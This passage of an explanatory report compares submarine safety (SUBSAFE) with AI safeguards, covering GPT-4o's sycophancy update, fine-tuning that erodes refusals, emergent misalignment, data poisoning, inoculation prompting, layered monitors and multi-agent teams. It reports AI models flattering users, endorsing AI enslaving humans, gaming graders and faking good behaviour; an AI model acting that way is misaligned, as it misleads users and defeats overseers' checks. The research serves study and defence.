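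No submarine sank because of the steel, but the case revealed a weakness in documentary proof that had stayed hidden for 32 years. Shipbuilders, inspectors and certifying officers could all do their jobs properly and still rely on the same false number. In the beta-factor model, the test certificate was a shared cause of failure. Fox News reports that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts and the risk. That is about 25 engineers working for a year to deal with figures that one person had changed. The case fits the asymmetry between quick weakening and slow strengthening better than anything else in SUBSAFE's history.

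In September 2024, a shipbuilding company in Newport News, Virginia, disclosed that some welders had knowingly broken welding rules. Other workers had noticed the bad welds, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The Navy judged that the welds were not on parts that affected safety, but it began checking 23 other ships, Air Force Times (2024) reports. The workers caught the bad welds because they could see them and were not relying only on paperwork.

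The Navy still faces pressure to save time. Hill (2026) reports in *US Navy ditch SSN post-shakedown in ‘calculated risk’* that in August 2026 the Navy's director of submarine programmes acknowledged a "calculated risk" in cancelling one new submarine's post-shakedown period. That period is set aside for correcting faults found during a vessel's first months at sea. The decision resembles the shortened overhaul of Scorpion, but there is no sign that the Navy waived any SUBSAFE requirement.

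The programme's greatest success came on 8 January 2005, when a navigation failure led USS San Francisco to run head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency system emptied the ballast tanks, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE could not have prevented the collision, but it helped the submarine survive because it protects against flooding whatever the cause.

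### Can organisations run risky systems reliably?

In the 1980s, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts and their colleagues began studying what they called high reliability organisations, which seemed to contradict Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Their examples included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. They found leaders who agreed that safety mattered as much as performance, constant learning from mistakes, plenty of backups, and a shared culture that let people act without waiting for orders.

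That culture was their answer to Perrow's problem of how to combine central control with freedom for the people on the spot. On the carriers, officers ran routine work by rank, but even a junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe.

In September 2026, for example, a junior navigation technician on USS South Dakota noticed the seabed rising fast and warned his crewmates before procedure required it. His squadron commander credited him with giving them time to react, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Removes Command Triad From Attack Sub After a Reported Grounding* (2026). The submarine may still have touched the bottom, though the Navy has not confirmed this. The Navy removed its captain.

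Dulac and colleagues argue that these organisations were not really complex and tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Safety was also the main purpose of much of the work, so it rarely conflicted with other goals. They also consider Roberts's definition too generous. She calls an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, but almost any dangerous activity passes that test if every second counts as a chance to fail. Their argument looks stronger since the Potomac collision, which happened where air traffic control had stopped keeping helicopters and airplanes far apart.

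The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The forces that handled the weapons were well funded and disciplined and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so their record should have readily supported La Porte and Roberts's theory. But Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

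Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, because the safeguards had interacted in ways that nobody had planned. He also argued that organisations learn less than they could because people hide or play down embarrassing failures. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Someone did stop the fighters, and a supporter of La Porte and Roberts could call that reliability. But Sagan's point about secrecy applies to submarines, since outsiders can count the ones that sink but not the near misses. Two senior members of the congressional committee that oversees the Navy learned of the South Dakota incident from the press.

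In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the more basic objection that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so nobody can say in advance which systems his theory covers. If submarines are complex and tightly coupled, as the chain of failures on Thresher suggests, SUBSAFE's six decades without a loss count against Perrow. But his defenders could reply that central valve controls and better ballast systems made submarines simpler or less tightly coupled, as he recommended, or that he expected such accidents to be rare. Hopkins's criticism seems right, because a theory that fits both the loss of a submarine and decades without one is difficult to test.

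### What SUBSAFE can settle

SUBSAFE shows that interdependent safeguards do not inevitably decay. An organisation can keep them strong for decades, and can notice and correct drift without first losing a submarine. The programme is much weaker evidence about whether other organisations could afford to do the same.

The Navy can pay crews while their submarines sit at a pier, and it has no competitors to take its customers. It also writes the rules, buys the submarines and operates them, so it can impose one standard on everyone involved. Leveson thinks private industry could adopt most of SUBSAFE's principles, and points out that many of the roughly 40,000 people involved work for private contractors. But those contractors work for the Navy, which will not accept a submarine without the right records. An airline or a bank would need a regulator or an insurer to enforce similar requirements,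 and independent checks on AI companies raise the same problem.

Even the Navy has had trouble paying for expertise. After cuts in the 1990s, the command that runs SUBSAFE hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998, but gained only about 300 overall. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he still worried about having enough engineers to check submarine work properly.

Slow-changing technology is probably the hardest advantage to copy. When a design stays much the same for decades, old tests and experience remain useful, and inspectors know what to look for. The Navy accepts new technology, including electronic steering controls, but cautiously. In November 2026, a supplier shipped a two-inch pipe fitting, the first 3D-printed part to meet SUBSAFE's requirements and the Navy's strictest standard for materials, according to MarineLink's *FMD Ships First-Ever 3D-Printed SUBSAFE Level 1 Component*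 (2026). The evidence for approving it included an underwater explosion test on another printed fitting. A company that changes its product every few weeks would have to gather new evidence each time or decide which of its old evidence still applied.

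## Later training that weakens a language model's safety training

AI companies update their language models several times a year, and a new round of training can weaken safeguards from an earlier round. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT begins with pretraining, learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model gets most of its knowledge this way, but at this stage it will continue harmful text as readily as harmless text. Developers then add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Later, the developer or a customer may train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A bank, for instance, might fine-tune a model on transcripts of its best customer service calls.

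All these stages adjust the same large set of numbers, the model's weights. Later training can therefore change the effects of safety training, even if it is only meant to teach the model about mortgages.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The release finished the next day. The updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

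OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave much more detail on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

GPT-4o's later training included reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

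For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, so training rewards flattery even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

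A staged release helps only if someone measures the right thing. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness because it relied on the same mistaken count as the template it checked. OpenAI should have given more weight to the expert testers' unease, which was more independent evidence.

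By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, no longer than releasing the update had taken. OpenAI still had the old model and ran it on computers it controlled, so it avoided CrowdStrike's problem of repairing millions of machines separately. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot reverse an update this way, because it cannot recall the copies.

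On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits would now be grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce smaller updates more openly. These measures address the main weaknesses, but they rest on OpenAI's own early assessment of what went wrong. Neither account gives figures for how much each change to the model contributed to the flattery.

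### Harmless examples and lost refusals

Researchers had shown earlier that well-meant training can weaken safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples largely removed the models' safety training. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless questions and answers also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, though to a lesser extent. A school that fine-tuned a chatbot to help with homework could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without noticing.

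Qi and colleagues contrast the 100 harmful examples with the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training. This doesn't establish that repair is harder than damage, because the larger figure is the number of examples used in the original training, not the number needed to restore the lost refusals.

Later studies have confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can reduce safety, but researchers disagree about why. Qi and colleagues suggested that models might forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with learning to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other explanations. In one, a safe model's weights lie in a "safe basin", a region where small changes leave safety intact, and training for a new task can push them out. Another attributes the loss of safety to how closely the new examples resemble those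 used in safety training. The basin explanation suggests limiting how much the weights change, while the other suggests choosing the new examples more carefully.

Developers can also correct the changes to a model's weights after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines SafeLoRA, which compares each change with a version restricted to directions that preserve safety. If the two differ too much, SafeLoRA uses the restricted version. This takes little compute because it requires no new round of training.

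### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where "alignment" means safety training and similar efforts. They argue that models tend to spring back to what they learned in pretraining.

The argument uses the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can compress it by giving likely words short codes. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 needs one bit, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten. The amount by which a model compresses a dataset therefore shows how well the model has learned that dataset.

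Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset *D*₁, a smaller alignment dataset *D*₂ and a very small later dataset *D*₃. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by that of *D*₂, and *l* the size of *D*₃ divided by that of *D*₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two datasets. When *k* is much larger than 1 and *l* much smaller, the theorem states that

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*),

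and that both rates are positive. The symbol Θ means that the two sides are proportional, give or take a constant factor. As the later dataset grows, the model gets worse at both earlier ones, but it loses the alignment data roughly *k* times as fast. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger, alignment deteriorates on the order of 1,000 times as fast. In the spring analogy, a stiff spring and a soft spring are joined end to end. The same pull stretches the soft one much more, and a small dataset is like a soft spring.

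The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. It also treats all three as a single dataset. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because real training happens in stages and recent examples can have influence far out of proportion to their number. In practice, a safety dataset a thousandth the size of the pretraining data changes a model's behaviour a great deal, which would not happen if only size mattered. The theorem is therefore more useful as a hypothesis about why alignment is fragile than as a forecast of how fast it will disappear.

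Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate the answers of later ones (forwards) and later versions to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. This is one of the fairer tests of the asymmetry, because each comparison uses the same two versions in both directions. The difference was often small, though. In one comparison using safety data, the error was 0.2320 backwards and 0.2327 forwards.

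In another experiment, models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples scored better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. If this holds generally, adding more safety training of the same kind could leave a model less safe after later training on unsafe examples. Larger models and those with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. However, none of the models in these experiments had more than 13 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and the researchers did not follow the effect through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

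According to the elasticity account, models return to whatever pretraining taught them, harmful or not, so changing the pretraining data might give them something safer to return to.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Besides reducing refusals, some later training causes harmful behavior unrelated to the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but in response to ordinary questions it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025.

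The fine-tuned model gave such answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% came from only eight questions, and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

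In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. This misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, because the misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

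Elasticity can't fully explain these results. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, so it had no safety training to lose. It became misaligned after training on insecure code but not on secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code must have added or strengthened something harmful.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was strongly active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

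Their explanation is that pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones, because a villain would be more likely to give such answers, and this makes the villain's other habits more likely too. One internal feature can thus be a common cause of many kinds of bad behaviour.

Later work supports this explanation but does not settle it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and linked them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates close to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds to the explanation. Models can learn to misbehave only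 in the narrow task, but broad misbehavior is more stable and efficient.

The effect remains hard to predict and measure. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies widely between questions, although the model's internal activity before fine-tuning gives some indication of which answers will change. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can also shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and why narrow training generalises so broadly remains an open question.

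### Fast repairs that may be incomplete

Emergent misalignment also provides some of the best evidence against the asymmetry. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of accurate health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

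Repairing the model used a fiftieth as many examples as damaging it, but the 6,000 used to damage it was the size of the original dataset, not the smallest number that would have caused misalignment. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after further training. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues do not claim that other kinds of misalignment would be as easy to fix.

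A year later, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such repairs can look more complete than they are. The paper examined three common remedies: mixing harmless examples with the harmful ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction instead of making it a general habit. Anthropic has used this technique to train its own models.

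All three remedies greatly reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual questions, but some of it returned when a question resembled the harmful training examples. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

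Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue here was an instruction to format answers as computer code.

| Test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, up to 90% insecure code in training | Under 0.4% | Under 2.1% |
| Cue, 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Cue, 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

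Training the model on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations after it had been trained on insecure code did not completely solve the problem either. The model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained a coding cue.

These results support the claim that weakening stays hidden until someone needs the safeguard. A thousand safe answers about road trips are little evidence that a model will answer safely about fishing trips. CrowdStrike's wildcard tests had the same limitation.

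These results only partly undercut the earlier evidence of quick repair. Dubiński and colleagues used general conversation as their harmless data, whereas the most complete repair by Wang's team used secure code, the same kind of task that had caused the damage. Training on secure code might remove more of the problem in coding contexts. The remedies are still worth using even if imperfect, since they often eliminate misbehaviour when no cue is present and make it less frequent when one is.

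Looking inside the model may reveal some weakening that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. This could give developers an early warning. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and an unfamiliar kind would be harder to find.

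### When clean examples make bad ones more harmful

In the experiments on conditional misalignment, harmless data limited the situations in which a model misbehaved. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that harmless data can sometimes make "poisoned" examples more effective. They call an example poisoned if it is meant to produce an unwanted trait, even a trivial one.

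In one of their experiments, a model learned answers to 600 questions about birds. Each question came from someone called Michael, and each answer was a nineteenth-century American bird name that is no longer used. When Michael later asked about other subjects, the model answered in a nineteenth-century manner only 8.1% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 questions from James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other people.

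Clarke and colleagues suggest that the original examples were ambiguous. Michael and birds always appeared together, so the model could link the old-fashioned answers to either. Linking them to birds required a smaller change, since it had little effect on conversations about anything else. In the examples where James and Alice asked about birds, the answers did not use old names, so the model linked the style to Michael instead. A simple statistical model of this process reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers treat the process only as a possible mechanism.

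The same thing happened with misalignment. The training examples showed a model gaming the way its work is graded, and were paired with an inoculation prompt. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were replaced with ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, it stayed at 4.5%. The increase is real but modest, and the rates after training come from the point in each run when misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest.

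The language experiments used two small models, and the effect weakened as the clean data became less similar to the poisoned data. With mathematics problems as the clean data, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poisoned examples alone. Companies train their models on much more varied data, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in practice. Still, the results of Clarke and colleagues, like those of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, give reason to doubt that checking examples one by one can show what a model will learn from them together.

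OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it combined changes that had each looked beneficial and the resulting model flattered users. Perrow's account of interactive complexity fits both cases, because the harm came from how the parts affected one another. Testing the finished model is therefore essential, even when every part has passed its own test.

### Safeguards that survive later training

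If models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, removing dangerous material from the pretraining data might give longer-lasting protection. Ji and colleagues thought that cleaning the data could help but would not be cost-effective. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that such cleaning can be fairly cheap.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from filtered text, which left out documents on certain areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pretraining collection as possibly dangerous. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those that seemed safe. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of training, and the researchers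 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

To test how long the protection lasted, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not weaken the filtered models' protection at all, but the same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

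This result reverses the usual advantage, because the person trying to weaken the safeguard now has the slow task. Fine-tuning can quickly revive knowledge that later training has suppressed, but a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the beginning. However, developers have to choose filtering early, as Onagawa's builders had to choose high ground. If they later discover that the filter missed a dangerous subject, they may have to repeat the pretraining or rely on less durable methods.

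A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it receives later, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking worked better in that situation, so the two methods partly covered each other's weaknesses. Combining them gave the best overall protection, but no defence withstood every attack tested.

The models were small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about biology, which don't measure whether someone could make a weapon. Ten thousand steps is also not much training for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than the extra computing power.

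Filtering's most important limit is that it seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or too compliant requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from many sources. Filtering out biology, for example, would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people. Removing stories about villains might weaken the persona features that Vetter's team traced to such text, but it might not, and it would also remove a large part of literature.

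A more targeted method is to block a tendency during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment in which researchers identified a part of a 14-billion-weight model's internal activity associated with personas, then removed it throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples. The rate of broad misalignment was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention. This is strong evidence that developers can prevent at least one known kind of damage. Developers would still need to test the model with cues from its training data, because a model with a rate of 0% on standard questions can still be misaligned when those cues appear.

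## Three studies of dependent safeguards in AI systems

AI developers increasingly combine safeguards because no training method is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management and describes AI systems that add filters and monitors to a safety-trained model. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

Three recent studies examine different ways such safeguards can fail together. Techniques can share a weakness, one wrong permission can undo many correct ones, and AI agents that each do their own job well can still leave some responsibility uncovered.

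### Techniques that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds more likely |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, following written principles |
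| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI, in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the results, and repeats |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty, and adjust it |
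| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals |

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. Human feedback, for example, could fail if an AI became far more capable than people, because raters could no longer tell whether its answers were true. Collusion between AIs would not affect human feedback, because people give the ratings. Dung and Mai made all 49 judgements by reasoning about earlier research, not by running new experiments, and call their analysis "highly exploratory".

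| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
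| AIs collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

A developer who combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation would have three layers that could all fail under the same five conditions. These techniques are also the easiest to fit into current training methods. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only the last condition could make both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained through debate.

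The table follows their summary, which is more favourable to some techniques than their discussion is. In the discussion, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that very capable systems could defeat Scientist AI. Because these judgements are so uncertain, the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

The condition about cost also differs from the others because a high cost may stop anyone from building Scientist AI but doesn't make it fail once built. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no definite weakness in the table, so they look like an ideal pair, but if companies refused to pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering would be left on its own with two known weaknesses.

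Two techniques threatened by the same condition don't necessarily fail together. If each failed half the time under that condition, independently of the other, both would fail only a quarter of the time. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely the conditions are or how often each technique would fail under them. Their analysis can identify poor combinations, but it can't measure how much risk remains.

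Dung told the magazine Foom that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth means for AI. A reader of the article objected that correlations don't matter when the danger is an intelligent adversary, who can make unrelated safeguards fail at once. OscarD made a similar point about attackers and weak layers. The objection is a good reason not to multiply failure rates when the adversary is capable. But knowing which weaknesses are shared is still useful, because a shared weakness lets an adversary defeat several layers with a single method.

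#### Measuring the overlap

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured a similar overlap among safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The test used 560 harmful actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
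|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. For the two judges, this number is the *n* for which 0.105ⁿ = 0.052, or about 1.3. The second judge therefore added roughly a third of a layer, whereas the rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two layers.

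Improving one layer may not improve the system as a whole. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but every harmful action that three judges and the original rules had missed still got through. A layer that differs from the others can also add little if it misses too much. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they had not been written for, so they added much less there.

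These results support Dung and Mai's advice to combine different kinds of safeguard, though the safeguards differ from those Dung and Mai considered. Some of the overlap between judges arises because certain actions are hard to recognise, and Yang estimates that share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method. No one was trying to evade the safeguards, so the near-independence of rules and judges might not hold against a determined attacker.

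### One wrong permission in a large catalogue

An AI agent may have access to hundreds of tools for reading files, searching databases or sending messages. For each tool, someone writes a permission stating what the tool may read and where that information may go. A program enforces these permissions, even when information passes through several tools. If someone mistakenly marks a confidential database as public, the program will allow its contents to leave.

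Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, studied how permission mistakes add up across a catalogue of tools. For the main experiment, Karunanithi simulated 2,000 catalogues of each size. In each catalogue, 30% of the tools read confidential data, and each of those had an 8% chance of a wrong permission. Karunanithi then tried to send information out from every tool that read confidential data.

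| Tools in catalogue | Confidential tools | Attempts blocked | Catalogues with at least one hole | Prediction from a 2.4% error rate per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% | 70% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

The prediction in the last column takes one line of arithmetic. An 8% error rate on 30% of tools averages 2.4% per tool. If errors are independent, the chance that a catalogue of *N* tools has at least one is

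1 − (1 − 0.024)^*N*.

Each attempt tests a single permission, so the share of attempts blocked stays at 92% however large the catalogue is. But one wrong permission anywhere in the catalogue is enough to let information out. To keep the chance of any such error in a 200-tool catalogue below 5%, the error rate for each confidential tool would have to be about 1 in 1,200.

Karunanithi acknowledges that the rising curve follows from the assumptions and is not a discovery in itself. Karunanithi also tested whether passing information through several tools would cancel some of the mistakes, and found that it did not. Two different enforcement programs made the same decision on all 488,400 paths that both checked.

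#### Mistakes that cluster

Mistakes in permissions tend to occur together when the same author writes all of them, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent. Karunanithi gave 15 AI models the organisation's policy and asked each to write access permissions for 19 confidential tools. Five models never granted too much access, while one granted too much for 17 of the 19 tools.

With that much clustering, a 200-tool catalogue behaves like one with about 5 independent decisions instead of 60. The chance of at least one hole falls from 99% to 35%, while the share of attempts blocked stays at about 92%. This estimate is rough, because it applies the clustering seen in models that made many mistakes to an error rate of only 8%.

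A shared cause therefore makes it more likely that all the backups fail, but less likely that a chain has any broken link. When a chain does fail, it has more broken links on average. For example, a vulnerable 200-tool catalogue has an average of about 14 holes when mistakes cluster, compared with about 5 when they are independent.

This partly supports the claim that weakening a safeguard matters more than strengthening one. One wrong permission is enough to open a sound catalogue, but a catalogue with 14 holes stays open until every hole is closed. If all 14 came from one careless author, though, a better author could close them together by rewriting the permissions.

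Karunanithi also tested the models on 114 real tools from four software services, grading them against rules written by experts. When the models had no policy to follow, their permissions blocked 89% of attempts on average, but 9 of the 15 models left at least one hole. With the policy, 6 did. One of the most advanced models made a single mistake across 93 restricted tools, and its catalogue still counted as open.

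An open catalogue may not lead to a data leak, and the study did not estimate whether anyone would find the hole or whether another safeguard would stop them. A company can also find these holes fairly easily, since they don't appear at random as mechanical failures do. A company with 60 confidential tools and three ways for information to leave could find every hole of this kind with 180 automatic checks.

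In one simulation, testing only one of those ways found holes in 30% of the 200-tool catalogues, although 99% had them. The checks also need a correct list of which tools are confidential. If the same person writes both the permissions and that list, the same misunderstanding may appear in both, as it did in CrowdStrike's template and validator.

### Responsibility that falls between agents

An individual AI agent can behave well while a team of the same agents does not. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported this gap across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reused many of the same materials to find out what causes the gap and how to close it.

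In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest brought the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

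Srinivasan and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In the others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, which could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers usually ran each arrangement about 30 times.

Teams of agents built less cautious programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

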